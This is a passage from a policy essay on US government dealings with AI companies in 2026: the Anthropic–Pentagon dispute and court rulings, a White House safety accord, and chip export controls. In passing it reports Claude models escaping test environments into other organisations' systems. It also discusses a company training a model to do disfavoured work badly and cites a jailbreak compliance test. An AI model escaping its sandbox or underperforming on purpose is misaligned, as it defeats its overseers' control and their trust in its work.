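Military contracts are the best documented of these arrangements because one of them ended in a lawsuit. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. TechSpot reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 raid in Venezuela and in the war with Iran. A contract like this binds both sides, but Anthropic cannot check how the military uses Claude because it cannot see the Pentagon users' requests. The contract's purpose is military strength, and it addresses safety only through the limits that the company can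 negotiate.

Government testing of new models is voluntary. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that provides for classified benchmarking of what AI models can do (AGORA, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). Officials presented the order as a way to lead the world in innovation and cybersecurity (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). In August the White House went through its testing framework with the leading companies but would not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were also unhappy. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy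 groups asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether government testers look for signs of misalignment or only for hacking skills.

The government has also acted much more forcefully. In June it effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by applying export controls to them, Fortune reports. It let Anthropic release them after working with the company on stronger security. So officials can quickly stop the release of a model they think is dangerous, but a pause would also have to stop training.

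The Genesis Mission is a joint science program that Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, and compared to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform, so that researchers at its national laboratories can work faster on subjects such as fusion energy and new materials. In December 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. The order binds federal agencies and requires the energy secretary to report progress to the president every year, but the companies joined voluntarily. Trump justified the program by citing a race for global technological dominance. Its safeguards mainly protect data and research from theft.

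Public ownership of AI companies has only been discussed. On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and that this would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had made a similar argument a few days earlier, and many Trump supporters were worried about AI companies' power and its effect on jobs. Trump's remark was not binding, and he presented the idea as a partnership, not as a way to beat China or keep AI under control.

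Owning shares in AI companies would give the US government a financial reason to want them to grow, and a pause in AI development would lower the value of its shares. The shares would not necessarily give it control. When the government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

### Who decides what Claude may do in war?

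Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI choose and kill targets without a person's decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, and they did not prevent the Pentagon from granting its clearance.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered his department to put such a clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

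Anthropic objected to autonomous killing and domestic surveillance for different reasons. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be terrible. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways lawmakers had not foreseen, so a use could be lawful and still be an abuse. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. He wants democracies to stay ahead of China, but he does not trust democratic governments with every use of AI that the law permits.

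The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law should set the limits, and its best argument concerned emergencies. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. Such a call could delay the response to an attack. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic understood that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

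Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

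Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He wrote that "WE will decide the fate of our Country", not an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the supply chain label and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defense. OpenAI soon made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater".

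The White House later made its side of the argument policy in a June 2026 directive on AI in national security. In it, Trump reaffirmed that military authority passes from voters to the president they elect and then to the troops, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). That chain does not include suppliers. The fact sheet also describes civil liberties as non-negotiable and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting them.

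### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two different laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to sue in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

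On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech without first giving it a chance to respond. The Pentagon's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a war. But the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Their remaining argument was that they could not trust the company because it had criticized the Pentagon in the press.

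Officials did not behave as if they feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." By April, other agencies were discussing how to use Mythos. But Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, and the Pentagon planned to finish removing Claude by September 30, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

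The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the opposite way on the second label on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized and necessary (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the department.

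On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to hear the case again, arguing that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. The full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

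The majority's reasoning has some merit because the finding that Anthropic cannot change an installed model covers only the current version. The Pentagon will want newer ones, and a company that objects to certain uses could train the next Claude to do them badly. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and that Michael had not explained why those tests would miss a hidden flaw.

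If the tests would miss deliberate sabotage, they may also miss misalignment that arises by accident in training, which could happen to OpenAI's models as easily as to Anthropic's. The Pentagon took the danger of an opaque, unreliable model seriously when it distrusted the maker, but then bought a similar model from a supplier it liked better. Anthropic, not the Pentagon, argued from the model's unreliability, and it did so for only one of its two limits.

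### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Four days after the appeals court's ruling, Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The other signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for all AI, and that same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. So the accord covers today's most capable models, not only systems far beyond human ability.

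Companies that train and deploy such models promised to set up four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems on their own.
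2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord gives more prominence to preventing loss of control than any of the earlier arrangements did. The signers had recent reason to worry about it. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. But Trump did not present the accord as a reason to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

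The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", and its signers acknowledged that a law might eventually make sense. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House is considering making it legally binding. For now, the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and none of the accord's four layers includes a report to the government. The signers also set no level of danger at which a company would have to stop training.

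The design resembles the American system for checking company accounts, which also combines internal controls, outside auditors paid by the company, and a board committee. But the law requires those audits, and since 2002 a federal board has inspected the auditors. AI auditors have no inspector, and the standards for their work are still new.

In May, the White House considered a working group to oversee the testing of powerful models before their release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the idea as an admission that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*). Four months later, Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, his AI adviser, credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

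In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators who work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. The law would also limit recursive self-improvement and the pace of the most advanced AI. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks AI can be built safely and partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He no longer thinks goodwill between companies and the government is enough, but he still relies on a version of the China argument.

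### The task force and the auditors

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force is to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups and the operators of critical infrastructure (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

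Trump wants the Super Intelligence Force to "ensure US lead in AI", in the words of Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It also has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and on how the government should oversee it, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* (2026). If the count began with the announcement, the report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Clayton is an intelligence chief, which makes him a natural choice for someone who sees AI mainly as a contest with foreign powers. He also used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, so he knows the kind of auditing that the accord imitates.

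The task force set deadlines for the accord at a meeting with the six companies on December 3. Each company has to form its internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. Reuters gives January 31 as the deadline for the minimum standards. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has agreed on what the auditors should measure. This is still quick progress for a two-month-old promise, and the public can check at the end of the month whether the companies have met the first deadline.

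### Who controls whom?

Someone who fears that partnership puts the state under the companies' influence can point to the accord, under which the companies choose their own auditors and have agreed to meet regularly to set the standards. The largest companies also see testing rules that the public does not. The government has also come to depend on the companies' products. Even after Hegseth labeled Anthropic a threat to national security, he gave his own department up to six months to stop using Claude, and TechSpot reports that other agencies were still using Fable and Mythos in August. A government will find it hard to regulate a supplier strictly if it can't do without that supplier, and owning shares in the supplier would make this harder.

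The opposite fear is that partnership puts companies under state control, and the government's treatment of Anthropic is the best evidence for it. The company refused two contract terms, and the president threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not cooperate during the handover. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the company's warning that the appeals court's decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Competition adds to this pressure because a rival can take the contract. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good safety practices, but in this case Anthropic kept its limits and lost the customer.

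Both fears seem justified, but about different things. The state has been strong when it wanted access to AI or wanted to keep a dangerous model off the market, but it has mostly left companies to check whether they can control what they build. Anyone worried about misalignment would want nearly the opposite. The main exception is the shutdown of Mythos and Fable in June, when officials acted on a danger in the technology, but their concern was security and they soon let the models back on sale.

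The dispute also tests Aschenbrenner's faith in courts, laws and institutions as restraints on the government. Lin ruled against the president within a month of his order and again in August, which supports Aschenbrenner's view. But another court deferred to the Pentagon, and Claude was being phased out of military systems whoever won. Davidson and colleagues hoped that AI systems could provide a further restraint by refusing to help their users seize power. Under the appeals court's ruling, the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for fear that it might build a model that refuses work the Pentagon considers authorized. The Pentagon presumably wouldn't claim a right to AI that helps with a coup, but the officials who decide what work is authorized are the same people the AI's refusal would have to stop.

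## What are chip export controls meant to achieve?

Anthropic fought the Pentagon over how the military may use Claude, but it wants the US government to put much stricter limits on chip sales to China. Export controls can appeal even to people who distrust both governments, because they slow a rival without giving the US government control of superintelligence.

Supporters give two reasons for the controls, often without distinguishing them. One is to deny China the compute it would need to match American AI. The other is to give the United States a long enough lead that it can give up some of it to work on safety. The first aim requires only that China end up with fewer chips, while the second also requires somebody in America to slow down.

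### What the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls. A company needs a license to send a covered chip or machine to China, and for the most advanced chips the bureau presumes it will deny the license. The rules also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American software or machinery, which includes nearly every advanced chip. This lets Washington stop a Taiwanese factory from making an AI chip for a Chinese designer.

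The bureau decides which chips to cover mainly by a score now called total processing performance. The score is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The first broad rules, which the Biden administration issued on October 7, 2022, covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so officials expected slow connections to make a fast chip much less useful.

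Nvidia then designed chips for China with the same calculating speed but slower connections. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials relied too much on connection speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale, and underestimated what a developer could do with many weaker chips. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and added a test of performance density, which divides a chip's performance score by its area, so that companies couldn't get around the limit by selling more, smaller chips.

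Controls on chip-making machines matter more in the long run because they affect whether China can stop relying on foreign chips. The best chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it can't legally sell them to China, as Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee on Anthropic's behalf in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Chinese factories have done better than expected with older machines. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone whose processor had 7-nanometer circuitry, well past the 14-to-16-nanometer level at which the United States had hoped to stop Chinese factories.

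In December 2024, the bureau tightened its controls on chipmaking machines and on the fast memory that AI chips need. It also added 140 organizations to its blacklist and exempted countries that adopted similar rules, such as Japan and the Netherlands, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Those two countries make much of the equipment, so the controls depend on their cooperation. In April 2026, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a bill to tighten the limits on machines further and align allies' controls with U.S. ones, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026).

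### Smuggling, renting and copying

Smugglers usually buy servers in a third country and ship them on to China. Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on December 3 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with the controls (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia and the Justice Department are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling there, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate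 hearing* (2026).

Chinese companies can rent advanced chips abroad more easily than they can smuggle them into China, and until recently American law mostly allowed these rentals. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to a Chinese customer over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on chips rented this way in Southeast Asia.

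A Chinese company can get around the controls by distilling an American model, which lets it benefit from the compute used to train that model without acquiring the chips that trained it. Anthropic argues that chip controls still help because effective distillation requires some minimum amount of compute. But copying explains much of why an enormous American advantage in chips has produced a lead of only months in models.

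### From bans to sales

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system and controlled the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. Officials stopped sales to China of the H20, a weak chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the limits, in April 2025 but allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

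On December 2, 2025, Chhabra asked senators not to let the much stronger H200 go to China. That month, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it there in exchange for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Nvidia would send the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

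The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into practice in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory speed is under a set limit. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit. An exporter must show that its sales to China won't make American customers wait longer for chips, and it can ship at most half as many chips to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment.

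Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress that very few H200s had arrived by July (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). American reluctance was only part of the cause, because China also required import licenses. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

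Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its third quarter. On November 17, the company said it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive days earlier and returned to the job on November 23.

A new rule that took effect on November 19 applies to chips that Chinese companies rent. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. Existing data centers over the limit have 90 days to get a license. Exporters also need a license to ship advanced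 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American. The rule also formally repealed most of the Biden framework, including its control on model weights.

The administration was divided over the new rule. Treasury and National Security Council officials wrote it, although the Commerce Department normally drafts such rules. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official who objected to secret testing rules, concluded that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

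### The case for denial

The 2022 controls were openly meant to deny China advanced chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains why they covered the whole country and not only its military. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, China tries to make its best commercial AI available to the armed forces, so controls on military buyers alone would achieve little.

Amodei made the best-known case for keeping the controls in January 2025, after DeepSeek released a reasoning model that seemed to match OpenAI's at a much lower cost. Many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei replied in an essay that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling by a factor of perhaps four each year. He said DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months old, at about the lower cost this trend predicted. He also argued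 that companies would spend any savings on training better models, so cheaper training would not reduce the demand for chips.

He expected AI that was smarter than almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of the relevant kind, some of them bought legally. He thought smugglers might bring tens of thousands into China but doubted they could bring in millions. He therefore expected controls to decide whether China also had such AI or whether, at least for a while, only the United States and its allies did. That temporary advantage might then become permanent through recursive self-improvement. He said the aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to keep the benefits of AI from Chinese people.

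This is an argument for denial and does not involve slowing down. It depends on the strong version of premise 1, that advanced AI will decide the balance of power.

Anthropic's 2028 paper adds safety to the aims of the controls and describes two possible futures. In the first, Washington has tightened and enforced the controls and stopped most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. They gain abilities in 2028 that China doesn't match until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the "breathing room" to set rules for AI. In the second future, Washington has left the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Because these models are cheap and Chinese companies and government agencies adopt them quickly, Beijing gains influence wherever the models spread.

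Anthropic also argues that a close race is dangerous in itself, because companies will release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about criminals and terrorists using Chinese models. They are weaker evidence that a Chinese system would escape its makers' control, because a model that complies with malicious requests is still following a user's instructions.

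Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. Tighter controls would handicap competitors that sell cheaper models, a crackdown on distillation would protect its product, and the paper's third recommendation, that the government promote exports of American AI, would help it find customers. Fewer chip sales to China might also leave more chips for American buyers. But Anthropic has given up some revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Nvidia has a commercial interest in looser controls, so neither company's position is good evidence of what the controls achieve.

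### How could a country spend a lead?

The simplest way to use a lead is to wait, and a shorter lead covers fewer delays. If every new generation of models had to wait the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for recursive self-improvement, and China never waited, a 12-month lead would cover four to six delays. A four-month lead would cover one or two, and would be shorter than the six months that Aschenbrenner allows for solving a serious alignment problem.

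A country could also use its lead in compute for safety research. If American companies have ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, they could give half of it to safety research and still have five times as much as the Chinese companies' total for everything else.

Safety rules, by comparison, would cost very little, according to Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* in Astral Codex Ten. The bills he considered, which were under debate in 2025, would make the largest companies publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and protect whistleblowers. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar testing, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million, while he expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would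 cost more than the tests, and suggested about 1 percent of training costs. Alexander added another 1 percent for later demands, such as outside audits. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold American lead in compute to about 9.8 times.

He also estimates that 10 times as much compute is worth one to two years. If each further tenfold increase is worth the same, his figures for other policies can also be converted into time. His figures for smuggling and sales come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and cover the computing power each country would add in 2026.

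| What happens | American advantage in compute | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 10x to 9.8x | 3 to 6 days |
| Half of American compute goes to safety research | 10x to 5x | 4 to 7 months |
| Ten rules each add 10% to training costs | 10x to 3.9x | 5 to 10 months |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 31x to 10x | 6 to 12 months |
| Washington lets Nvidia sell its most cost-effective chip to China | 30x to 1.7x | 15 to 30 months |

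These conversions are rough, and distillation makes the lead in models shorter than the compute figures suggest. But even if Alexander underestimates the effect of safety rules by a factor of ten, one such rule shortens the lead by less than smuggling does. He therefore doubts that people who attack safety rules for helping China but say nothing about chip sales have thought hard about the race. His main example is David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who opposed safety regulation and worked to loosen the export controls.

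Alexander's estimate shows that most current safety proposals can't make the United States lose the race with China. It doesn't cover a pause, which would shorten the US lead by a month for every month it lasted if China kept going at full speed. The estimate therefore leaves open how long the United States could pause without losing.

A national lead is also hard to use for safety because individual companies usually decide whether to slow down, and an American company's closest competitors are also American. If Anthropic waits for 90 days, OpenAI and Google can overtake it, however far behind China is. Chip controls don't prevent this. To use the lead for safety, the American companies would have to slow down together, or the government would have to make them.

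### Three objections

The first objection is that controls push China to make its own chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that they have "clearly accelerated" a long-standing effort to do so. Rhodium Group's *All In* called the 2023 rules a bet that time and innovation were on America's side while China looked for substitutes. Anthropic replies that China's big subsidy programs began years before the controls. It also cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei's total output of computing power is 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

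Both sides could be right, since China can try harder to make its own chips and still fall further behind for years. The controls are a safer bet for people who expect superintelligence by 2028 than for people who expect it in 2045. If it comes late, the controls may have done little except push China to build its own chip industry.

Controls may also make the security dilemma worse, because they strengthen Chinese suspicion that American calls for caution are a way to hold China back. They could lengthen the leader's lead and still leave it less able to slow down. By Armstrong and colleagues' formula, if controls lengthened the lead from 0.3 to 0.5 but doubled the runner-up's enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Nobody knows how much enmity the controls add, and China had reasons to distrust the United States before 2022.

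The last objection is that controls make an agreement with China harder to reach. Supporters usually answer that the controls provide leverage, and Anthropic expects a large US lead to strengthen Washington's position in talks with Beijing about AI safety. But the controls provide leverage only if the United States is willing to relax them in return for something, which conflicts with the aim of permanently denying China advanced AI.

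Alexander points out that safety advocates want chips to carry tags that let governments track their location, which would help to catch smugglers now and to monitor a pause later. Such tags would be easier to require in chips that American companies design than in chips that Huawei designs. If export controls speed up the switch to Chinese chips, they may make a future agreement harder to verify.

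### Why sell chips to a rival you distrust?

Officials who favor sales often distrust China as much as those who oppose them. They think the United States gains more from China depending on American technology than from China being short of chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia's sales in China also take business from Huawei. Huang adds that American companies need to compete abroad, and told Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The January rule that allowed H200 sales also presents them as a way to protect American leadership in AI.

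Chhabra replied that the Chinese Communist Party wants other countries to depend on China and will not accept dependence itself. Alexander similarly argues that China can buy American chips while developing its own, because its government doesn't have to let the cheaper product win. China's behavior in 2026 supports both arguments, since it limited how many H200s could enter the country when it had the chance to buy them. A supporter of sales could answer that three years of controls had taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, and that earlier sales would have worked better. The events of 2026 can't settle that, but they do suggest that it is now too late to make China dependent on American chips.

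Some defenders of chip sales to China argue that America should keep its lead modest, because a very large one would frighten China into working harder. Alexander observes that anyone who believes this can't also oppose safety rules on the grounds that they might shrink the lead.

### What is an unspent lead worth?

The earlier worked example shows how the two purposes differ. There, racing was worth 0.588 to an American who trusted the state completely and put the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent. If better chip controls raise the American chance of winning from 80 to 90 percent and nobody slows down, that value rises to 0.644. If the United States instead uses the extra lead for safety, so that its chance of winning stays at 80 percent but the risk of catastrophe falls to 20 percent, the value rises to 0.672.

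With these numbers, spending the lead is better if the original risk is above about 22 percent, and otherwise keeping it is better. An unspent lead loses value as AI becomes more dangerous, because it helps only if somebody stays in control. At a risk of 10 percent, the higher chance of winning adds 0.072. At 50 percent it adds only 0.04, while spending the lead to cut that risk by a third would add 0.14. So someone who supports chip controls because AI is dangerous should care a great deal about what happens to the lead, while someone who mainly fears Chinese power can be satisfied with the lead itself.

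Almost nobody has promised to use the American lead over China to develop AI more cautiously. In the better future that Anthropic's paper describes, the lead is still growing in 2028, whereas it would level off or shrink if the United States were using it to slow down. The paper's three recommended policies would all lengthen the lead, and none would require an American company to use it for caution. Anthropic has since gone further than the paper by delaying its own training and proposing a law to slow the whole industry, but Congress has not passed such a law. The Trump administration gave up part of the American advantage in chips in return for a 25 percent tariff and in the hope of keeping customers in China, rather than to allow more caution.

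A lead may be useful even before anyone decides how to use it, because the government can build one now and slow down later, when the danger is clearer. This is roughly Aschenbrenner's plan. But if Chinese chipmakers improve, the lead may not last until then. Officials will also still be afraid of China, and any delay they order will visibly bring China closer. They would find it easier to keep a commitment made in advance, such as a legal waiting period that begins when tests show a certain level of danger, than to decide to slow down in the middle of a race.

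## Do people who make this case think misaligned AI is unlikely?

Some people who make the China argument think misaligned AI is unlikely, and President Trump has said so bluntly. Others consider it a serious danger but still refuse to pause. Many more talk about China without saying whether they think people can keep AI under control. These views matter because whether a government would slow down during a race depends partly on whether its leaders see a reason to.

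Each of these positions calls for a different reply. Evidence of misalignment might change the mind of someone who thinks it unlikely, but it would do less to move someone who has already weighed the danger and thinks a Chinese victory would be worse. Nobody can predict how it would affect someone who has never given a view on the danger.

### Calling it a hoax

On September 14, 2026, Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He claimed there was a conspiracy against AI and data centers, and that it pleased only China. The day before, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

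Trump's reasons mostly concerned the people giving the warnings. He grouped them with people who warn about climate change, which he also calls a hoax, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them. That is a reason to take the warnings more seriously, since executives who ask for rules that would cost them money are more believable than those who ask for subsidies. The one safeguard he offered, a strong and smart president, concerned his own government. A president can restrain companies and generals, but that doesn't mean he could restrain a system that its own makers had lost control of.

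Some officials have a more coherent reason to dismiss the danger. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea that artificial general intelligence is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as Transformer reports. Someone who believes this has little reason to fear losing control of AI soon, but equally little reason to fear that China will use it to dominate the world. The remaining argument for beating China is the ordinary one for leading in any valuable industry. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accordingly describes victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", whereas Trump's slogan about winning assumes much more powerful AI.

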